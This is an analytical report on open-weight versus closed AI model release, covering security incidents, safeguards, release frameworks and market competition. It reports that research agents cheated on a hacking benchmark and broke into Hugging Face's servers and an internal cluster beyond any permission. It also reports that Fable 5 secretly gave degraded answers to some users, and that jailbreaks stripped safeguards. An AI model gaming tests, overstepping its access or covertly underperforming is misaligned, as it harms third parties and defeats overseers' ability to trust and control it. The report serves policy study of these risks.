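The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. The break-in gained them no points because most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, though they wrongly assumed that the grader also checked their method.

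OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have helped. In a later test, the settings it uses for ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this claim benefits from hindsight because it improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an account by outside researchers who spent six days at the company. It covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

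The case is strong evidence against assuming that closed developers control their models. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but staff who saw early signs didn't recognise how serious they were, and the victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that known security practices would have prevented these incidents. Saxe blames a culture that is more like a graduate student laboratory and puts staff under constant pressure to release the next model. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) doubts that OpenAI's new caution will last under that pressure.

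The case also supports keeping the most capable models closed. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the research model, removed the available copies and locked the weights in restricted storage. If it had published those weights in June, anyone could still be running the model.

### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, Hugging Face first tried closed models through their developers' APIs. The safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. No stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. The model also helped decipher most of the encrypted instructions the agents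 had used.

Hugging Face's first account didn't name the closed models. A later post, quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The story favors open models, which Hugging Face's business depends on, but the company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar problem in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests.

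Closed developers can make exceptions for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after the attack. A company could apply in advance, but it would still have to send sensitive evidence to someone else's computers, and the provider could later withdraw access. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry review of the incident, argues in a post for the training organisation SANS that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

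This is good evidence that open weights help defenders, at least those with suitable hardware and skilled staff. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 could analyse this attack even though it was months behind the frontier at hacking and completed no exploits in the American and British government tests. Defenders may get much of the benefit of open weights from models that are less useful to attackers.

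### Theft of weights

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall the copy. Theft may be worse than an open release in one respect, because the thief has the model while most defenders don't.

In the best-known break-in at a closed developer, hackers took product secrets from OpenAI, but not weights. ITPro covered the incident in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

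The July incident is more worrying. The agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and, according to Axios, could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's summary mentions no theft of weights, but the agents were looking for test answers, and an intruder with similar skill could have looked for the weights instead. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights, but the incident suggests that until then its research systems were not secure enough for anyone to assume the weights would stay closed.

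### Misuse that gets past safeguards

Criminals can misuse a closed model without stealing it if they can get around its safeguards. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques for doing this. The company aims to make finding jailbreaks difficult and to fix the serious ones before anyone uses them.

Attackers have already used closed models in serious operations. A wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, describes two. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets. Three months later the security firm Gambit reported that one person had used two AI services to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. A wiki is a weak source for the details, but the second case illustrates a limit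 of monitoring, because neither company sees all of an operation divided between two services. Banning an account also does not undo the harm already done, and the user may be able to open another.

Developers can make their filters stricter, but stricter filters will also refuse more people like the investigators at Hugging Face. A closed model therefore doesn't rule out misuse, though it makes misuse harder to carry out and easier to detect. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't face the developer's filters or monitoring.

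### Faults outsiders cannot see

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model notified users if a safeguard had passed their request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with one exception. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the exception as requests that looked like attempts at distillation. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes it more broadly as requests for help with training frontier language models. Users who made these requests got worse answers without being told, so a researcher comparing Fable 5 with another model could have published misleading results.

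Researchers objected strongly. Lambert called any model that secretly becomes less capable for some users "categorically misaligned". Anthropic backed down within about two days and made the downgrade visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Public criticism worked quickly here, but people can only object to a policy they know about. OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission in May, and the public learned of it that summer only because the later attack had a victim outside the company.

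Open weights prevent part of this problem. A developer can't secretly change a copy that runs on someone else's machine, so researchers can be sure they are all testing the same model. The copy may still contain faults that nobody has found.

### Dependence on one provider

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model because of the bypass Amazon had found. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

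In this case, the power to withdraw a model worked as intended. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the government feared, a quick suspension might have prevented serious harm. But customers lost the model for almost three weeks over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. The suspension would not have affected a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines. The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, warns that other countries may turn to Chinese AI if the United States can cut off access at will.

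### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often argue that open models, like open-source software, are safer because many people can look for faults in them. The Stimson Center says a large, varied community may find bugs that one company's staff miss. Brookings, another American think tank, adds that anyone can scrutinise an open system.

The argument holds for the programs that load and run a model, because they are ordinary code, but it is weaker for the weights. A programmer can find the line of code that lets an intruder in, understand the mistake and change it. Nobody can read trillions of numbers this way, so reviewers mostly have to run the model and look for bad behaviour. Even when they find some, they may not know which weights to change. Anthropic, which has an interest in this debate, reasonably argues that software flaws are generally easier to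 find and fix than jailbreaks.

Repairs also spread differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. The maintainers of open-source software can't force people to install an update, but people who run a faulty program are usually at risk themselves, so they have a reason to replace it. A faulty model often puts someone else at risk, and a criminal may keep an old copy because the new version refuses more requests.

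Far fewer people can repair a model than a program. A volunteer with a laptop can correct a program and send the change to its maintainers. Fine-tuning can adjust a model fairly cheaply, but fixing a fault from early in training may require repeating much of that training, which few outsiders could afford even if the developer had published the data.

Even in software, public code doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined it well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices and known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. Anthropic could scan this library and more than 1,000 other projects because their code was public, but the wolfSSL flaw had remained until someone with a powerful closed model looked for it.

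### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early access to its best hacking models. About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within a month most had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

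Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing's 200 or so places covered at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, so a repair by one of them can protect millions of people. But such repairs don't protect a small company's own website or a hospital's old equipment. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

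Finding flaws has been much easier than getting people to fix them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure this only for open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own products without announcing it.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Known to be fixed | Share fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
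| 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger | 5,087 | 217 | 4% | EconoTimes |
| 30 November, Anthropic's newer figure | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

The November figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*. Anthropic had warned in May that it was probably undercounting, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Such undercounting may explain part of the difference between 217 and 629. Even at 629, most of the reported flaws have no confirmed fix.

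VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of the model's findings, which makes the programme look worse than it is. Most of those findings were still awaiting outside review, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Outside reviewers had confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 they had checked. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, makes a stronger criticism of reports that reach maintainers without this review. It found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

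Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Anthropic plans to shorten its usual 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. This may encourage faster fixes, but it will put more pressure on volunteers who already can't keep up.

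Saxe thinks the government should have let companies release models like Mythos more quickly. Saxe argues that defenders are already using AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known bugs. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, but the argument fits the public evidence reasonably well. Still, attackers could change their methods once they had such a model.

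Limited release was therefore a reasonable choice in April, when no comparable model was freely available. It gave the makers of important software a head start of less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. After that, denying defenders access did much less to keep similar abilities from criminals. Wider access would help organisations that can repair their own code, but overloaded volunteers need more people and money to fix the flaws they already know about.

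## Releases between fully open and fully closed

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview and kept its weights private. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights two weeks later. Developers who want neither a fully open nor a fully closed release can delay releasing the weights, widen access in stages, give the weights only to people they have vetted, let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers, or publish weaker models while keeping the strongest closed.

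### What each option keeps and gives up

Delaying the release of a model's weights postpones the benefits and risks of openness but doesn't by itself reduce either. A delay therefore helps only if someone uses the time, perhaps to fix vulnerable software or to finish a test that might change the decision to release.

In a staged release, the developer opens the model to larger and larger groups and watches what happens before each step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can notice unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model. But early users often reach the model through a filtered API, and their behavior there is a poor guide to what other people will do with the weights on their own machines. Staging is therefore probably better at finding faults in a model than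 at predicting misuse.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes vetted access for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights. dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two large stores of genetic and health data, similarly check who applicants are and how they will protect the data. Vetted researchers could do almost everything that an open release would allow, including studying the model's internal states and testing its safeguards, but hobbyists and small businesses would get no access. A single leak would also turn vetted access into an open release, as happened to Meta's first LLaMA within about a week. The report also suggests sandboxes, where researchers work with a model without receiving its weights. This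 makes a leak less likely, but whoever runs the sandbox can limit what the researchers do.

With hosted fine-tuning, the developer trains a private version of its model on examples that a customer supplies. A publisher could adapt a model to a language that the developer had neglected, while the developer could monitor use and close accounts. But the publisher would have to hand over its data, and would lose its version if the developer withdrew the service. Tse and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's refusals, and that even harmless training data can accidentally weaken them. The developer can still test each version and keep its filters in place.

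Google and OpenAI publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. People who need privacy or low costs more than the strongest model still get much of the value of openness. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, managed with a model that was months behind the frontier.

However, a weaker model can become stronger after release. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It reports in the model card for GLM-5.3 that the newer model uses the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text. That training more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench. A well-funded group with the June weights could have tried to do the same itself. A developer that wants to publish an older or weaker model therefore has to consider what others could add to it.

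The Chinese company MiniMax has tried a variation on this option. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. According to MiniMax, M4 broke published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing. How well the restriction works will depend on whether these abilities are absent from the public weights or the model still has them but refuses to use them.

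### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a method for choosing among these options. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier. Its limits come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets red lines (outcomes that nobody should accept) and yellow lines (early signs that a developer needs more safeguards) for hacking, biological threats and other dangers. Many measures in the earlier framework depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so the new method adapts them for developers that will soon lose that control.

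The developer first assesses the **deployment environment**, meaning where people will run the model, for what purpose and under whose oversight. The owner of an API can see and restrict some of this. After an open release, a bank, a clinic or a criminal may run the same model.

The next judgment concerns the **threat source**, whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. This may be a malicious user, a careless company or a fault in the model. The framework separates ordinary users, who rely on tools made by others, from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources similar to those of the model's developer. In practice these groups help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download.

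**Enabling capability** is the model's ability to contribute to a particular harm, especially by giving an attacker abilities they would otherwise lack. A closed developer can assess its model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. A developer that publishes weights has to assess the most that a well-resourced group could do with the model after training it further.

Lastly, the developer judges **societal resilience**, or how well a society can prevent the harm or recover from it. This might include how quickly organisations fix their software, or whether companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

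How much danger a release creates depends on the environment, the threats and the capability. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society is resilient enough to absorb. Whether the same weights are acceptable could therefore change from year to year. An open release can also raise resilience by giving defenders a tool they can run themselves, but only if they adapt faster than attackers.

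This reasoning leads to the framework's main rule, that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The framework gives no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose testers score hacking ability from 0 to 100 and the developer of a closed model has to add strong protections at 60. A developer that publishes its weights might have to act at 45, because it can't count on filters and bans to stop some of the misuse. The framework allows the threshold to rise if outside researchers and defenders get better at finding and countering threats.

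The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgment | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have modified maliciously | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take extra measures | Restricts or stages the release, for example by starting with vetted researchers or an API |
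| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release; if the weights are already public, relies on measures by others, such as hosting sites and defenders |

Models more capable than the best closed models need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below that level need only light checks. Developers should also periodically review whether successive releases have added up to a large risk. This partly answers the objection that judging each release by its marginal risk misses small increases that accumulate.

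The framework is a sensible list of what to consider, but it deliberately has no formula for weighing the four judgments, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer that wants to publish also has a reason to conclude that society is resilient.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company would publish the model in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Launch partners would get access first, which Axios described as limited to controlled environments. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions.

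The delay mainly affected the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as available through an API and subscriptions starting at $18 a month, with the weights still to come. They appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

GLM-5.3 belonged at least in the yellow zone when Z.ai announced it. It was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and many hospitals and small public bodies were poorly prepared for an attacker with such a tool. The cost of running it offered some protection. Cornelißen notes that even the most heavily compressed version is 217 gigabytes, and that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could only just load a better version. That expense would stop most bored teenagers, but it is small for an organised criminal group.

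The yellow zone allows a staged release, so Z.ai can fairly say it followed the framework's recommendation. But after two weeks it made the full weights public, which the framework's table reserves for the green zone. To move the model there, Z.ai would have needed good evidence that even a maliciously modified copy posed an acceptable risk, or that defenders had become much better prepared. The model card gives no results from the safety evaluation.

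Tse and colleagues nevertheless cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, writing that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its evaluations. Their source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, before the evaluations had finished. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so the example is a company's favourable account of itself. Concordia AI's praise isn't fully independent either. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher there, told Reuters in August that the delay showed Chinese risk management "becoming more sophisticated", and later gave feedback on the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

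### Whether the delay changed the risk

Delaying a release prevents the harm the model would have caused during the delay. In the earlier hospital example, a release adds 30 successful attacks a year, so a two-week delay prevents about one. Any larger benefit has to come from what people do in those two weeks.

Defenders could have used the two-week delay to repair software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its collaborators, including Tsinghua University and the security company Qi An Xin, used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. That is a benefit, but Z.ai announced these findings on 14 August, so the work came before the delay. Two weeks is also very short for fixing the flaws a model finds. Even Anthropic's planned deadline for serious flaws will give maintainers 30 days.

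Z.ai could also have used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards. It said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who run the weights elsewhere can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Z.ai conceded when it announced GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people would change or use the model. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

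The delay might have mattered more if the evaluation could have stopped the release. Perhaps it could have, but Z.ai announced an approximate release date before it had the results, and outsiders can't judge how close the company came to changing its mind. Cornelißen makes the same point about what the delay achieved, and finds it more newsworthy that a company known for fast releases postponed one at all because of a model's hacking ability.

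The delay probably reduced the risk from GLM-5.3 very little. AISI had found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and two weeks lengthens that gap by only about a tenth. The delay may matter more as a precedent. Wagner thought it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for holding back weights, and Ma reports that DeepSeek has since published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. A later developer could wait longer, publish its test results and say in advance which results would make it withhold the weights.

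### Safeguards that have to survive release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs protections inside the model. The most promising method is to filter the training data. Before training begins, software scans the documents and removes those with hazardous material, such as detailed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. An attacker can't recover this material by removing the model's refusals, and has to teach it to the model instead.

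Studies from 2025 found that filtering can work well for biology. Casper and colleagues report that it significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous topics. According to Tse and colleagues, it was also much harder to train that knowledge back into filtered models than into models whose developers had added protections afterwards, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. In a study led by O'Brien, which Casper worked on, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper were therefore partly assessing their own research in their review, but they openly discuss where filtering has failed.

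In one of those failures, researchers found a version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. That result is hard to compare with the successes because developers often don't say how much data they removed. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science. It seems to work much less well against a narrow topic within a field, or against a general tendency such as producing abusive text. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, since they are better at working out general knowledge from scattered facts. A developer may not discover that its filter was inadequate until the end of a long and expensive training run.

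Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it receives later. A model that never read about a dangerous technique may still understand a description that a user supplies or a search tool retrieves.

Hacking is a harder case than biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive skills from defensive ones. GLM-5.3's new hacking skill also came from practice tasks after the main training, which a filter on the original text wouldn't have removed. Z.ai says the ability grew faster than it expected, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the model's skill at building exploits went beyond what the company had intended. Z.ai could have stopped this training earlier or chosen other tasks, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders.

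Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing them nearly as much work as training the model again. Unlearning is meant to delete a model's dangerous knowledge. Neither is reliable yet. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge without deleting it, and that researchers have defeated the best methods with little effort. Some tests have made safeguards look more durable than they were.

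Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically hope only to make removing safeguards more expensive. That still helps against attackers with little money or skill, but it helps less if a professional team removes the safeguards once and shares the modified model. The problem may also get worse as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

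A newer idea that would avoid some of this is to train selected abilities into separate modules, then leave the dangerous ones out of the public release. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Others have proposed encrypting parts of a model so that nobody can run or change it without a key, but this too is unproven on frontier models. No published method would yet let a developer release a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 and be confident that its safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker.

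### "Beyond the Binary" and the burden of proof

Özcan and colleagues would open advanced models only if there were "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Judging by the technical record so far, few developers could provide such evidence for a model with strong hacking abilities.

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model become more open as its developer shows that it is safe. They recommend doing this through a safety case, a document in which the developer makes a precise claim, presents evidence for it and explains why the evidence is sufficient. A developer might claim, for example, that a model gives people without training no substantial help with a particular kind of attack. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, since formal international standards take too long to write. Özcan and colleagues think many existing models could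 stay open, but they accept that some future ones may never qualify, which would leave most of the world without them.

Özcan and colleagues support this with a contrast from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated R1, with few constraints, that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. The comparison shows how little one company's caution achieves if another can publish a similar model without checking it. It doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous, since general tests don't measure whether a model can help people make weapons, as they acknowledge.

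One objection to the proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on openness alone. Nobody can prove that a powerful model is safe, so if developers must keep the weights closed whenever the evidence is uncertain, almost every strong model will stay closed without its developer having to show that this is safer. Closed models have their own dangers, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. The harm from keeping a useful model closed is also harder to see than the harm from releasing a dangerous one. For example, nobody will investigate if a clinic never gets a model that it could have run on its own computers.

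Özcan and colleagues can fairly reply that nobody can recall published weights. This justifies asking for stronger evidence before an open release, but not releasing closed models without any evidence, because withdrawing a closed model can't undo a break-in it has already caused.

The objection also somewhat overstates what Özcan and colleagues propose. They say that most of their measures would strengthen the safety of advanced AI generally, and they worry about the opposite imbalance, in which European regulators examine closed models rigorously while similar open ones get little attention. Still, their central rule applies only to opening a model. A fairer version would require every frontier developer to make a safety case for how it plans to release its model. Developers that publish weights would have to show what happens after someone removes the safeguards, and closed developers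 would have to show that their monitoring works, that their weights are hard to steal and that their staff will notice when a model escapes a test.

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is closer to this, since it calls for developers to weigh the added risk of openness against the added benefits, and it accompanies a framework that sets red lines for frontier models in general. Under either approach, someone other than the developer would need to judge the evidence, whereas Z.ai itself decided that GLM-5.3 was ready.

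## Competition, cost and concentration of power

Whoever controls a model can decide who uses it, how much they pay and when they lose access. Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model spreads this power. A start-up can build on the published model without paying to train its own. Customers can move from one host to another, so no single supplier can dictate the price. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines also keeps its data there, and the developer can't take the model away.

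The argument concerns both market power and political power over access. Market power lets a company charge far more than its costs because customers have no good alternative. Political power over access lets a government or company decide who may use a model, regardless of what they would pay. A country that gets very cheap models from a single foreign supplier may be free of market power but still exposed to political power.

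### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, much of the technology industry signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and not to restrict open models too early. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but reply mainly that closed models can fail too and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Stanford's James Landay thought the letter did not go far enough.

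Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three big companies missing from the list, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic is not among them.

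Most of the signatories would profit from cheap models. Cheaper models get used more, which increases demand for the chips Nvidia sells and the computers Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out. Hosting companies such as Together AI have little to sell unless somebody publishes weights, while DoorDash, Uber and Spotify are customers who would like to pay less. OpenAI and Google have less obvious reasons to sign, since Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that both still depend on closed models. But both also publish smaller open ones, and signing didn't commit them to publishing anything else. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, also signed, and all four have contributed evidence or arguments to this debate.

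Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban. He disputed the letter's claims about security but agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He supports restricting chip sales to China, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two measures would also weaken Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

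### Prices and the cost of entry

Much of the public evidence about competition comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one interface. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market in 2025. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably keener on open models than most.

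In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service and found that open models cost 90 per cent less than closed models of the same ability. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model, but any host can download an open model and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of running it.

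Open models also seem to have helped lower prices. Mozilla found that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. According to Business Standard (2026), Mozilla attributes much of this fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek, which forced other companies to respond in 2024. It is hard to say how much open models contributed, because better chips and more efficient methods would have lowered prices anyway, and Mozilla campaigns for open source.

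The average price OpenRouter's customers paid fell from $0.88 per million tokens in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes 28 per cent of this fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, 33 per cent to the reuse of stored input, and 16 per cent to a larger share of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. Open weights were therefore an important cause but not the main one. The 28 per cent may understate their effect, because it leaves out any price cuts that closed developers made to keep customers.

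There is also good evidence that open weights make it cheaper to enter the market. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source entrants drove the rapid growth in the number of models, developers and hosts. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. In June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published a Qwen-based model, though few cities could afford to train such a model from scratch.

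But most of these entrants adapt a model that someone else trained. According to Hugging Face figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads. The decisions of a few developers therefore affect thousands of derived models.

### Market share and switching

If open models are so much cheaper, one would expect customers to have abandoned closed ones. In 2025 they mostly hadn't.

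| Period | What OpenRouter's data show | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | Closed models have about 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | Open-weight models have nearly a third of tokens | Business Standard |
| June 2026 | The five models with the most tokens are all open-weight | Business Standard |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | Chinese models, most of the leading ones open-weight, have 53% of tokens | Yicai Global |

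Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and performed better on standard tests. To estimate the waste, they recalculated the bill as if these customers had used the open models instead, which lowered average prices by more than 70 per cent. Across the whole market, they estimated the saving at $24.8 billion for 2025, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

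Those totals are rough because the data cover a small part of the market. They also leave out the cost of switching and anything the tests don't measure, such as reliability or trust in the supplier. Nagle, chief economist of the Linux Foundation, doesn't think the customers are all making a mistake. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle explains that companies build and refine whole systems around a closed model, so moving may be expensive at first even if it saves money later.

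A year later, open models had overtaken closed ones by volume on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that two DeepSeek models had led for five weeks in a row. The change is partly due to AI agents, which repeatedly send the same files and instructions to a model as they work. In October, the average request from an agent contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person. Agents may therefore give a cheap model a large share of tokens even if it doesn't have many customers. In June, open models led in tokens but not in requests.

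Revenue is a better measure of market power, but recent figures are scarce. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models had roughly a third of usage and only 4 per cent of revenue. The revenue figure is close to Nagle and Yue's 2025 figure and may be just as old. Even if open models now have a larger share, their prices are so low that they can account for most usage and still earn much less than half of the revenue.

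Economists disagree about how strongly customers respond to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, plots the price of each model against its use and suggests that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides much of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent price cut increases use by slightly more than 10 per cent. Their estimate is preliminary, but it is more consistent with the shift to open models in 2026.

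Evidence on switching is mixed too. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many applications used several models at once and that new models gained customers within weeks. Demirer and colleagues also found that more firms now use several models, but that most firms still concentrate on one. Large companies can evidently switch if they want to. The telecommunications company AT&T runs about 25 per cent of its AI work on open models, some of them Chinese, and expects to reach 80 per cent.

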